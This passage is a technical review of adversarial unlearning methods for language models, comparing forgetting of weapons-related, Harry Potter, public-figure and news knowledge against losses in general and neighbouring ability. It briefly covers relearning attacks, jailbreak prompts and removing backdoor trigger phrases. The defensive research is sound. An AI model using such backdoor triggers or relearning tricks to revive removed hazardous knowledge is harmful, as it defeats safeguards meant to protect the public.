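$$\sqrt{0.2^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.45$$

and the loss of 1.2 points is 2.7 times as large. With many runs, a ratio of 2 would be enough to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. With three runs on each side, the threshold is about 2.8. The MMLU loss falls just short of it and the AGIEval loss, at 3.3, just clears it. Since both scores moved the same way, the adversary very probably does cost RMU some general ability, but three seeds leave the amount vague. The 95% interval for MMLU runs from roughly zero to 2.5 points.

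Those errors describe only the variation between training runs. A model that answers 59% of 1,000 questions correctly also has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions. If all the models answered the same questions, most of this error cancels in a comparison between two of them, but it still limits how precisely the result applies to the whole benchmark.

AGIEval fell further than MMLU at both stages. RMU without an adversary lowered AGIEval by 3.7 points, and adding the adversary lowered it further, by a little over half that amount. On MMLU, RMU alone caused almost no loss, and most of the drop came from adding the adversary.

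### Why the adversary helped gradient ascent

By contrast, adding the adversary to gradient ascent improved retained ability. Plain gradient ascent cut MMLU by 11.9 points, and the adversary restored 8.6 of them, a gain six times its standard error. The AGIEval gain of 1.9 points is much weaker evidence, because the published standard error for the adversarial runs is 6 points, ten times the figure for RMU with the adversary. One of the three runs may have gone badly, or the 6 may be a misprint for 0.6. With a standard error of 0.6, the gain would be about 2.4 standard errors, still short of the threshold.

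Sheshadri and colleagues do not explain the improvement, which is surprising because training against an adversary should, in principle, change the weights more and so do more harm to the model's other abilities. One possible explanation is that plain gradient ascent was run without the Alpaca batches, in which case part of the 8.6 points came from the Alpaca instructions. Their description does not make clear whether it was.

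Their description of the retain loss is also inconsistent. In the equations, the model processes WikiText passages without the perturbation, but according to the text, they keep it for WikiText and remove it only for Alpaca. The version in the text would train the model to handle ordinary prose while its activations are perturbed, which might protect general ability better than an unperturbed retain loss. Their published results don't show which version they ran.

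Whatever the cause, the result mainly shows that gradient ascent was a weak base method. Plain RMU kept 59.2% on MMLU, compared with 56.6% for gradient ascent with the adversary, and it also held up better when the researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge. A developer with both methods available would have little reason to choose gradient ascent, with or without the adversary. The RMU rows are therefore the better guide to what a developer loses by adding an adversary to a good base method.

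### What the lost ability bought

With the adversary, RMU lost 1.2 points of MMLU and 2.1 of AGIEval but forgot more. Its score fell from 31.9% to 25.0% on the biology questions and from 28.4% to 24.4% on the security questions. These drops are 2.4 and 3.5 times their standard errors. Guessing scores 25%, so by this test the adversary removed everything plain RMU had left. The adversary lowered gradient ascent's score by 10.5 points on biology but by only half a point on security, so the paper's claim that it helped gradient ascent by "a large margin under all evaluations" is too strong.

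RMU alone lowered the biology score by 30.6 points and the security score by 14.8, with a loss of 0.7 points on MMLU. Adding the adversary lowered the two scores by another 6.9 and 4.0 points, with a further MMLU loss of 1.2. The adversary's smaller reductions are partly unavoidable, because a score can't usefully fall below the guessing level and the last few points are usually the hardest to remove. Still, the comparison is between models that have forgotten different amounts. Sheshadri and colleagues used Li and colleagues' settings for RMU's steering length and retain weight, so there is no plain RMU run that forgets as much as the adversarial one. Plain RMU with a lower retain weight might also have reached 25%, but these results don't show how much MMLU it would have lost.

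Li and colleagues describe WMDP's 3,668 questions as only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and a score at the guessing level doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. So Sheshadri and colleagues tried to recover it by training the unlearned model for 20 steps on a single batch of two examples from the forget set. They tested the model after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest score. Two examples can't teach a model much biology, so any large recovery must come from knowledge still in the weights.

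They summarise the outcome as the share of the lost score that relearning restored. If $S_0$ is the original model's WMDP score, $S_u$ the score after unlearning and $S_r$ the score after relearning, the share is

$$\frac{S_r-S_u}{S_0-S_u}$$

On average it was 74.7% without the adversary and 59.9% with it. The separate cases behind those averages differ a good deal.

| Base method | Topic | Adversary | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of loss regained |
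|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Biology | No | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
| | | Yes | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| Gradient ascent | Security | No | 30.1 | 42.2 | 12.1 | 92% |
| | | Yes | 29.6 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 76% |
| RMU | Biology | No | 31.9 | 50.3 | 18.4 | 60% |
| | | Yes | 25.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 | 48% |
| RMU | Security | No | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
| | | Yes | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |

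*The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on security. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.*

Without the adversary, the model unlearned with gradient ascent regained everything it had lost on biology and ended slightly above the original model. The choice of base method mattered more than the adversary. RMU without the adversary regained an average of 52% of what it had lost, while gradient ascent with the adversary regained 78%.

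In the table, relearning won back about as many points with the adversary as without it, 15.9 on average against 15.7, and the two figures are identical for RMU on the security questions. The recovered share fell from 74.7% to 59.9% because the adversarial models started relearning from a lower score, which makes the denominator larger. After relearning, they still score 2.2 to 7.6 points below their plain counterparts, which is better, but there is little sign here that the knowledge took more retraining per point to recover.

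None of those four final gaps reaches two standard errors. For RMU, the gaps are 7.3 points on biology (standard error 9.4) and 4.0 points on security (standard error 2.3). All four favour the adversary, which is somewhat reassuring, but the biology and security scores come from the same trained models, so they are not independent. The adversary's purpose is to protect against relearning, but for RMU there is stronger evidence that it reduces general ability than that it provides this protection.

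### Harry Potter

The second experiment started from "Who's Harry Potter", a method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich. They rewrote passages of the books to replace names and inventions specific to the series with generic ones, then fine-tuned a model on the result. This trains the model towards the generic text but not explicitly away from the original. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a loss that an adversary could oppose, so they built a contrastive version that also trains the model to predict the original text badly. They then added an adversary that searches for activations that make the original text likely again. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and trained every version on 100 batches of 16 texts, with four steps per batch. The contrastive runs also included batches of ordinary conversation to keep training stable.

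The familiarity score measures how much the model still knows about Harry Potter after unlearning. GPT-4 reads the model's continuation of a prompt related to the series and grades it from 0 to 3 based on details that the prompt did not contain. A grade of 3, for an explicit name or a detail unique to the books, counts as 1. A grade of 2, for something typical of the books, counts as 0.2, and lower grades count as 0. The score is the average over all continuations, so ten continuations with one grade of 3 and two of 2 would score $(1+0.4)/10=0.14$. Besides the basic test, four harder ones either put the prompts in Spanish or add a plea meant to persuade the model to help, a summary of the plot, or the opening lines of the first book.

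| | Original model | Who's Harry Potter | Contrastive version | Contrastive, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.7 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Familiarity: basic | 53.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Spanish | 68.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak plea | 46.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Plot summary in the prompt | 57.5 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| Book excerpt in the prompt | 70.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

*All scores multiplied by 100. For MMLU higher is better, for familiarity lower.*

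The contrastive version lowered MMLU by 1.1 points and the adversary lowered it by another 1.7, so the adversary accounts for about 60% of the total loss. The 1.7-point loss is 2.5 times its standard error. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report how many runs these standard errors are based on, so the appropriate significance threshold is uncertain, but the size and direction of the loss match the RMU result.

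The benefit gained in exchange for the 1.7 points depends on the test. Averaged over the five tests, familiarity fell from 59 to about 6 with the contrastive method, and to about 3 with the adversary added. The adversary helped most clearly when the prompt contained a plot summary, where familiarity fell from 11.6 to 3.9, a drop of more than five standard errors. The contrastive loss had done worse on that test than the original method, so part of the adversary's gain only made up for that. On the test with the book excerpt, the improvement of 0.4 is well within the noise.

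A developer might reasonably skip the contrastive step and compare the adversarial model with the original method. In that comparison, the loss is 2.4 points of MMLU, and the familiarity gains range from 0.9 to 3.2 points across the tests.

### Were the side effects minimal?

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the adversary improves the removal of weapons knowledge "with minimal side effects". That is a fair description of RMU's loss on MMLU, which was 1.2 points on a score of 59. It fits the loss on AGIEval less well, since 2.1 points is 6% of what RMU scored without the adversary. For Harry Potter, they write that the adversary improves robustness "without sacrificing the model's performance on other topics", but later report that it beats both rivals on every measure except MMLU, the only measure of other topics in that experiment.

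Raw MMLU scores make the loss look smaller than it is, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the four-choice questions right. Plain RMU scored 34.2 points above that 25-point baseline, and the adversary removed 3.5% of them. The contrastive Harry Potter model scored 20.6 points above it and lost 8%. Llama-2-7B-chat had fewer points above the baseline, so a similar drop was a larger share of them.

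The team got similar figures in its other uses of the adversary. When it removed backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that unlock harmful answers, from five models, MMLU in most cases ended between half a point and one point lower than without the adversary, and in one run 2.3 points lower. In the jailbreak experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the latent and embedding adversaries together lowered MMLU by 2.6 points compared with plain refusal training. A loss of one or two points of MMLU is therefore about what to expect from this team's settings, with gradient ascent as the exception.

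The unlearning evaluation does not measure fluency. The same team reported MT-Bench grades for its jailbreak work, but only multiple-choice tests of general ability for unlearning.

The more serious gap is that the average can hide large losses in individual subjects. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a 1.2-point drop in the mean could come from every subject losing 1.2 points, or from three subjects losing about 23 points each while the other 54 stay the same. A model that falls from 59% to 36% in a subject is closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to its original score.

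There is good reason to suspect something like the second case. Li and colleagues claim that RMU maintains general ability in biology and computer science, but their virology scores dropped sharply even without an adversary. The adversary makes the model suppress the forget texts even when their activations shift, so it probably widens the region of activations that the training damages, and virology lies close to that region. The WikiText retain set offers little protection because few of its articles are about viruses.

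Other researchers have started to report a separate score for the subjects nearest the forgotten topic. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), a method without an adversary lost only 0.23 points of overall MMLU after unlearning WMDP's security material, but 3.0 points on the adjacent subjects. After unlearning the biology material, it lost 1.2 points overall, the same as the adversary's loss with RMU, and 1.0 on the adjacent subjects, so the damage was not concentrated there. The overall score alone therefore doesn't show whether the adjacent subjects lost much more. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) likewise treats MMLU as an "undivided general-utility control" and adds matched three-part tests on WMDP.

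MMLU is an even poorer test of retained ability after Harry Potter unlearning, because it has no literature subject. A model could lose its knowledge of other fantasy novels, British boarding-school stories or J.K. Rowling's biography, and its score would barely change.

The missing scores for weapons unlearning would take little work to obtain. LLM-LAT's *WMDP Unlearning* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains the Zephyr model trained with RMU and the adversary, and anyone can run it on MMLU subject by subject. The collection does not include a matching RMU model without the adversary, which is needed for the subtraction. LLM GAT's 64 unlearned checkpoints, which come from eight methods, include RMU both with and without the adversary.

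## Public figures and news: lost neighbour knowledge and fluency

The weapons and Harry Potter experiments tested retained ability only with broad exams. Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on facts close to the forgotten topic, so their results are the most direct evidence of how an inner adversary affects neighbour knowledge.

Their framework, Latent Adversarial Unlearning, adds the adversary to gradient ascent and NPO to make AdvGA and AdvNPO. They ran all four methods in three versions: with no retain loss, with next-token cross-entropy on the retain set (which they call gradient descent), and with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) retain loss. Each adversarial run has a plain counterpart with the same retain loss.

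The results on the RWKU benchmark are averages over ten runs, each training a separate copy of the model to forget a different well-known person. The retain set came from texts the model had generated about other, unrelated people. A run to remove Stephen King would therefore include no retain texts about horror fiction or the films based on his books, and the retain loss could protect that knowledge only indirectly. The forget and retain losses had equal weight, and every run lasted one epoch.

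### What happened to the neighbour questions

The scores below are ROUGE-L recall. The forget score averages fill-in-the-blank, direct and adversarial questions, and the neighbour score averages only the first two types. The benchmark paper, *RWKU* (2024), reports about 57 neighbour questions per person, so one point on the ten-person average corresponds to about six questions. Yuan and colleagues give no standard errors, and a gap of a point or two may be noise.

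| Model | Base method and retain loss | Forget, without adversary | Forget, with | Neighbour, without | Neighbour, with | Relative change in neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent, none | 68.4 | 57.2 | 79.8 | 74.0 | −7.3% |
| | Gradient ascent, cross-entropy | 68.8 | 62.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 | −2.1% |
| | Gradient ascent, KL | 66.1 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 69.9 | −7.4% |
| | NPO, none | 40.3 | 15.5 | 75.1 | 63.3 | −15.7% |
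| | NPO, cross-entropy | 46.3 | 21.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | −7.8% |
| | NPO, KL | 45.4 | 19.5 | 77.6 | 69.4 | −10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent, none | 52.4 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 24.3 | −41.3% |
| | Gradient ascent, cross-entropy | 56.3 | 42.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 | +1.2% |
| | Gradient ascent, KL | 59.7 | 49.2 | 64.6 | 59.8 | −7.4% |
| | NPO, none | 38.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 | 58.6 | −12.1% |
| | NPO, cross-entropy | 40.5 | 20.2 | 70.3 | 61.1 | −13.1% |
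| | NPO, KL | 41.4 | 20.7 | 71.6 | 63.0 | −12.0% |

*Before unlearning, Llama-3 scored 76.9 on the forget questions and 87.6 on the neighbour questions. Llama-3.1 scored 66.2 and 72.0.*

The adversary lowered the neighbour score in eleven of the twelve comparisons. With NPO, it lowered the neighbour score by 6.0 to 11.8 points and the forget score by 20 to 26 points, roughly half the forget score that remained after plain NPO.

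The choice of base method again mattered more than the adversary. On Llama-3, plain NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss forgot more than all three adversarial versions of gradient ascent and kept more neighbour knowledge than two of them. On Llama-3.1, plain NPO with the KL loss forgot more and kept more neighbour knowledge than both adversarial gradient-ascent runs that had a retain loss. AdvGA without a retain loss forgot more than plain NPO, but its neighbour score fell to a third of the original. AdvNPO forgot much more than AdvGA and kept more than twice as much neighbour knowledge.

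### Neighbour points lost per forget point gained

A simple exchange rate sets the neighbour loss against the extra forgetting. If $F$ is the forget score and $N$ the neighbour score, then between any two models

$$\text{rate}=\frac{N_{\text{start}}-N_{\text{end}}}{F_{\text{start}}-F_{\text{end}}}$$

On Llama-3, adding the adversary to NPO without a retain loss lowered $F$ from 40.3 to 15.5 and $N$ from 75.1 to 63.3. $N$ therefore fell by about half a point for each point $F$ fell ($11.8/24.8\approx 0.48$). The same ratio for plain NPO, measured from the original model, is $12.5/36.6\approx 0.34$.

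| Base method and retain loss | Llama-3: base method | Llama-3: adversary | Llama-3.1: base method | Llama-3.1: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, none | 0.92 | 0.52 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent, cross-entropy | 0.77 | 0.27 | 1.53 | −0.05 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 1.12 | 0.46 | 1.14 | 0.46 |
| NPO, none | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| NPO, cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
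| NPO, KL | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

*Arithmetic from the scores in the previous table. Lower is better; a negative rate means that the neighbour score rose.*

On Llama-3, the extra forgetting from the adversary is about as efficient as NPO's own. It is less efficient without a retain loss, more efficient with a cross-entropy retain loss and equally efficient with a KL one. This is a good result for the adversary, because NPO has already lowered the forget score. The score then has less room to fall, and each further point is likely to damage more neighbour knowledge.

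The results are less favourable on Llama-3.1. Plain NPO with a retain loss lowered neighbour knowledge by only 0.4 points with KL and 1.7 with cross-entropy, but adding the adversary lowered it by a further 8.6 and 9.2 points. With the KL loss, the adversary accounts for about 96% of the total drop, compared with 45% on Llama-3.

For gradient ascent, the adversary's rate is always lower than the base method's. As in the weapons experiment, this is mostly because the base method does badly, usually losing about one neighbour point or more for every forget point.

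Yuan and colleagues did not include a plain NPO run that forgot as much as the adversarial one. Their table allows a rough substitute, because dropping the retain loss also makes NPO forget more. On Llama-3.1, going from NPO with KL to NPO without a retain loss gained 3.1 forget points and lost 4.9 neighbour points, a rate of 1.6 neighbour points lost per forget point gained. Dropping the cross-entropy loss gave the same rate. Adversarial training gained far more forgetting, at a rate of 0.42 to 0.45. On Llama-3 the rates were closer. With KL, dropping the retain loss had a rate of 0.49 and adversarial training 0.32, and with cross-entropy the rates were 0.23 and 0.24. These rates rest on differences of a few points, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that adversarial training is at least no worse than weakening the retain loss.

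### The figure in the abstract

Yuan and colleagues write in their abstract that their methods improve unlearning by over 53.5% and "cause only less than a 11.6% reduction in neighboring knowledge". The second figure does not hold as an upper limit, because five of the twelve adversarial runs in their RWKU table lost more neighbouring knowledge than that (12.0%, 12.1%, 13.1%, 15.7% and 41.3%). Four of those five runs are on Llama-3.1.

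The 11.6% figure is probably an average, since the twelve relative changes average a loss of 11.3%, the figure the paper's introduction gives instead. But the 53.5% improvement can't be an average over the same twelve runs, whose forget scores fell by 37.7% on average. It is closer to the 53.9% average for the six NPO runs, which lost 11.9% of their neighbour score. Together, the two figures are therefore roughly right for AdvNPO, though the neighbour loss should be given as "about" 11.6% rather than "less than" 11.6%.

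Both figures compare the adversarial run with the plain unlearned run. The loss is larger when measured against the original model, which is the one a developer would be replacing. The three AdvNPO models lost 20% to 28% of the original model's neighbour score on Llama-3, and 12.5% to 19% on Llama-3.1.

### General ability and the entropy score

The claim that the adversary has almost no effect on general ability holds for most of the runs. Yuan and colleagues report four of RWKU's five general tests, leaving out MMLU. Across the twelve comparisons, the adversary lowered the reasoning score by an average of 0.2 points and the truthfulness score by 1.1. Truthfulness fell in nine of the twelve, a small but fairly steady loss on scores of about 36. The benchmark has only 50 truthfulness questions, so a 2-point drop for one model is a single question.

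Factuality, which RWKU measures with trivia questions, moved by less than 4 points in eleven comparisons. The exception was gradient ascent without a retain loss on Llama-3.1, where the original model scored 61.2, the plain unlearned model 48.7 and the adversarial model 28.8. Adversarial training therefore cut the score left after plain unlearning by about two fifths, although the model was supposed to forget only one person.

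The same model's fluency score rose from 695.2 before unlearning to 726.6 after gradient ascent and 730.1 with the adversary. The score is the n-gram entropy of the model's answers to general instructions, so it rises when their word sequences become more varied. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) uses base-2 logarithms for the same measure, which gives a text whose $n$ word sequences are all different a score of $\log_2 n$. If RWKU's scores are in hundredths of a bit, as their size suggests, the original model's answers were as varied as about 124 different, equally common sequences, and those of the model unlearned with the adversary were as varied as about 158.

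Longer answers can raise the entropy score without being any better. An answer with 100 different sequences scores 664, and one with 200 scores 764. The damaged model may have written either good English with wrong facts or varied nonsense, and its entropy score is consistent with both.

The adversary changed the entropy score most for NPO without a retain loss on Llama-3, where the score fell from 695.9 to 663.1. This might mean more repetition, but answers about a fifth shorter would produce the same drop. Entropy rose slightly in all six comparisons with gradient ascent and fell in all six with NPO.

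Later work shows the same weakness more clearly, because it sets entropy beside a judgement of quality. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, relabel the measure "repetitiveness", which is a more accurate name. They add a win rate, for which a language model compares the original and unlearned models' answers to the same instructions:

$$\text{WR}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}}$$

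On RWKU, direct preference optimization (which trains a model to prefer one answer to another) raised the entropy score of Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model from 708 to 722. Its win rate was 0.20, where 0.5 means the model answers as well as the original. Judged by entropy alone, the model would seem slightly more fluent than the original.

Entropy is better than MMLU at detecting when a model collapses and starts to repeat itself, but it is a poor guide to smaller losses. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raised the learning rate of plain NPO fourfold on Llama-3.2-3B. Entropy fell from 725 to 209, and the judged quality of the answers fell from 45% to 9%, where 50% means parity with the original model. MMLU fell only from 56.2 to 54.0.

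Its absolute value also depends on the test. The unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 637 in Singh and colleagues' main experiment and 752 in a later experiment by Peleg and colleagues, though both used instructions from the same set. That 115-point gap is more than three times the largest change the adversary made in Yuan and colleagues' runs.

RWKU also measures how badly the model predicts passages from its pretraining data, some about the target and some unrelated. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a test of forgetting, but it also bears on fluency. With the KL retain loss on Llama-3, the adversary raised the prediction loss on unrelated passages from 230.8 to 340.8 for gradient ascent and from 236.9 to 318.1 for NPO. The loss on passages about the target rose by 129 points for gradient ascent and 94 for NPO, so the increase on unrelated passages was about 85% as large. This would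 be a serious side effect, and it does not show up in the two models' entropy scores, 712.6 and 697.1.

The pattern doesn't hold elsewhere. On Llama-3.1 with the same retain loss, the adversary cut gradient ascent's prediction loss on unrelated passages from 223.0 to 67.2, less than a third of the original model's 218.2. Unlearning should not make a model so much better at predicting ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss either result, and the measurement or the table may contain an error.

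### News articles

The second benchmark, MUSE News, tests whether a Llama-2-7B model can forget one set of BBC news articles and keep another. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) says the articles date from after Llama-2's release, so the model could only have learned them when the benchmark's builders fine-tuned it on them. The questions are narrow because the builders' prompt, printed in *MUSE* (2024), told GPT-4 to write questions that common knowledge alone can't answer, with a short answer copied word for word from the article.

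The retained-knowledge score therefore measures whether a model still remembers specific details it learned recently, and is a weak measure of older knowledge or general ability. Yuan and colleagues trained for ten epochs here and kept the checkpoint with the best trade-off. Their results table labels the retained-knowledge column as if it covered the forget set, but their appendix shows that it covers the retain set.

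| Base method and retain loss | Forgotten articles, without adversary | Forgotten articles, with | Retained articles, without | Retained articles, with | Change in retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, none | 53.8 | 41.7 | 44.4 | 39.6 | −4.8 |
| Gradient ascent, cross-entropy | 61.4 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 38.8 | −11.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 62.9 | 58.8 | 50.9 | 52.2 | +1.3 |
| NPO, none | 9.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 7.3 | −3.7 |
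| NPO, cross-entropy | 52.1 | 45.6 | 40.2 | 39.7 | −0.5 |
| NPO, KL | 54.8 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 43.4 | −5.5 |

*Scores on questions about the articles. The original model scored 63.9 on the articles to be forgotten and 55.2 on those to be kept.*

Adding the adversary lowered the retained score by 4.1 points on average, but the individual results are erratic. The cross-entropy retain loss went with the largest drop for gradient ascent and almost no drop for NPO. Two of the six runs had relative drops larger than the abstract's 11.6%, at 23.0% and 33.6%. The 33.6% drop matters least, because plain NPO without a retain loss had already reduced the retained score from 55.2 to 11.0, and the adversary removed only a few more points.

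NPO with the KL loss is the most useful result for a developer, because the base method already mostly works. Adding the adversary improved forgetting by 11.7 points and reduced retained ability by 5.5, a loss of 0.47 points per point gained. That rate is close to the adversary's rates on RWKU, and the base method's was 0.69. Gradient ascent without a retain loss raised the model's tendency to recite the articles it was meant to forget from 58.4 to 73.5, and adding the adversary lowered it to 22.8.

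### Stricter tests of over-forgetting

RWKU's neighbour questions improved on MMLU, but its ROUGE-L scoring is lenient. If the right answer is "Durham, Maine", a model that answers "Bangor, Maine" gets half credit. Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgements on 360 questions and found poor agreement, while a language model judge agreed with the human raters almost perfectly. When they used that judge on RWKU, the ranking of unlearning methods changed. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) keeps RWKU's original scores only as a tuning aid that takes little compute and for comparison with older work.

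Plain NPO looks more damaging when the judge scores the answers than it does in Yuan and colleagues' table. When Singh and colleagues removed ten people from Phi-3 Mini at once, the share of correct neighbour answers fell by more than a third, from 59.6% to 38.8% on fill-in-the-blank questions and from 60.8% to 38.0% on direct ones. Yuan and colleagues' plain NPO runs lost at most 14% by ROUGE-L. Scoring explains only part of the gap, because the models differ and removing ten people at once is harder than removing one. Still, the judged losses give reason to suspect that ROUGE-L's partial credit hides some of the damage in Yuan and colleagues' runs, with and without the adversary.

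A single neighbour score also averages over questions at very different distances from the forgotten topic. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning most reduces performance on the retain examples whose activations lie closest to the forget set. *RippleBench* (2025) measures accuracy as a function of distance and finds that all eight methods it covers also reduce accuracy on topics far from the target.

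Peleg and colleagues built the most detailed test of this kind, a benchmark called SUITE. It covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster and Britney Spears's conservatorship, each with 25 facts to forget. Its retain questions are sorted into 16 tiers, from closest to the topic to furthest from it. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier asks about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, and later tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Some questions copy only the form of a forget question, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Others share only a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep.

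They trained models on a simpler dataset and scored them with both an older style of test and SUITE to see what the older one would miss.

| Retain questions, % correct | Original model | Gradient ascent with retain loss | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older-style test | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| SUITE: same shuttle, other facts | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| SUITE: close topics | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
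| SUITE: more distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| SUITE: same form of question | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| SUITE: shared word | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| SUITE: general knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

*Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after unlearning the Challenger disaster.*

The older test of retained knowledge reuses the retain questions from training, so a model can score well by memorising them. On that test, NPO nearly tripled the model's score. On new questions, the NPO model lost almost two thirds of its score on the shuttle and a fifth on more distant topics, while its general knowledge hardly changed. The RMU model kept its scores on nearly everything except the shuttle, where it scored zero, and questions containing the word "Challenger". When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in that word, it kept repeating the word "Answer".

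Fluency can also fail around the forgotten topic. Peleg and colleagues also unlearned all four topics in turn, using SUITE's own training data, and counted gibberish replies to questions about the forgotten facts. Gradient ascent with a retain loss produced gibberish 84% of the time and NPO 25%, yet both models' MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original model's 58.0. RWKU computes its entropy score on unrelated instructions, so a model could answer every question near the forgotten person with gibberish and keep a normal fluency score.

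Neighbour damage also varies with the model and the topic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* lists plain NPO among the methods that disturb adjacent material at least as much as the forget set when removing weapons knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. On the Harry Potter books, NPO disturbs the forget set more than the adjacent material. *RA²* (2026) adds that a model may answer a clean question correctly but go wrong when a harmless prompt mentions something near the removed topic. RWKU's neighbour questions do not test this systematically.

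Better retain data reduces some of this damage. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent with a retain loss had an average retain score of 45.2 when trained with SUITE's graded retain questions and 23.8 with the simpler data, compared with 51.1 for the original model. NPO's score barely changed, at 39.8 and 40.8, although it forgot much more thoroughly. Yuan and colleagues' retain sets contain texts about unrelated people and, like the simpler data, lack questions at the edge of the topic. Part of the neighbour loss in their adversarial runs may therefore come from the retain set, and an adversary trained alongside retain texts closer to the topic might do less harm.

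Nobody has yet checked this with SUITE. The ten methods it compares include gradient ascent and NPO, but none has an inner adversary. Peleg and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to train on one topic and 45 minutes to evaluate, so an adversarial run with three to four times the training compute would take only about five to seven hours, including evaluation.

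## How layer, norm budget and attack steps change the result

Each comparison of training with and without the adversary tested a single configuration. Yuan and colleagues, for example, attacked layer 4 with six steps in all their main runs. The layer, the norm budget and the number of attack steps all affect how strong the attack is, and so how far training has to change the weights to resist it. Researchers have varied these settings mostly to find a configuration that works, and they discuss the effects on forgetting far more than those on neighbour knowledge.

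### Which layer to attack

A perturbation passes through every layer after the one where it is added. In a 32-layer model, 28 more layers process a perturbation added at layer 4, but only four process one added at layer 28. An early perturbation therefore has more influence on the output, and adversarial training teaches more of the network to withstand it. However, the earliest layers mostly represent the words themselves, so a perturbation there may have the effect of changing an input word without reviving a forgotten fact.

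Yuan and colleagues moved the perturbation from layer 0, the token embeddings, up to layer 30 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attacking shallow layers gave the strongest unlearning, except that attacking the embeddings was entirely ineffective. As the layer got deeper, the scores converged to those of the same method without an adversary. Attacking deep layers therefore adds compute and changes almost nothing, so it probably does little harm to neighbour knowledge either.

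They attribute the advantage of shallow layers to their greater effect on the output, which also makes the perturbation easier to optimise. Dang and colleagues measured something close to that effect. They took the average activation $h$ on forget texts, added a fixed noise vector $\xi$, and computed how much the output of the following layers, $g$, changed relative to its size:

$$\Phi=\frac{\|g(h+\xi)-g(h)\|^2}{\|g(h)\|^2}$$

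This sensitivity fell with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so deeper layers need a larger disturbance to produce the same relative change. The measurement supports Yuan and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because it used noise, whereas an adversary chooses the direction of the disturbance.

Part of the reason is probably that activations tend to get longer with depth, so the same budget allows a smaller relative change. A budget of 2, for instance, could change an activation of length 5 by 40%, but one of length 40 by only 5%. A layer sweep with a fixed budget therefore also changes the relative strength of the attack, and an adversary at a deep layer that looks useless may just have too small a budget.

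Dang and colleagues found a similar problem with plain RMU. With the target length fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. They then set the target length to a multiple of each forget text's activation length, and unlearning worked at most layers. On the WMDP biology questions, this version lowered accuracy by a further 13.1% on average in the early layers and 15.6% in the later ones. The experiment had no adversary, but it shows that rescaling the target alone can make unlearning work at a layer where it had failed.

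Yuan and colleagues give a different reason for the failure at layer 0. They intend the perturbation to approximate an adversarial suffix, and they argue that changing the embeddings alters the entire prompt. But their perturbation at layer 4 also covers the entire text, and a suffix can't change the activations of earlier words at any layer because Llama models read from left to right. Their argument therefore doesn't explain why layer 4 works and layer 0 doesn't. Scale may be a better explanation here too. Token embeddings usually have much smaller norms than later activations, so a budget that suits layer 4 could effectively replace the words of the forget text at layer 0, and the weight update would then suppress the wrong text. Attacks on embeddings can still be useful in other settings, since Xhonneux and colleagues' jailbreak defences rely on them.

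*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combines an inner adversary with two safeguards for retained ability, also includes a layer sweep on Llama-2-7B-chat and TOFU. Layer 10 worked best, and layers 0–2 and 20–30 worked poorly. They argue that perturbations in the first layers change only lexical features, while the last layers are too close to the output for the training signal to update the weights effectively. They call layer 10 the "Semantic Entry", the point where the model moves from syntax to meaning. This is plausible, but a sweep of final scores can't confirm it, because a norm budget that was too large for the first layers and too small for the last ones would give the same pattern.

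RMU's forget loss compares activations at a single layer, so a perturbation added above that layer has no effect on the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results by perturbing the layer immediately before the one RMU uses.

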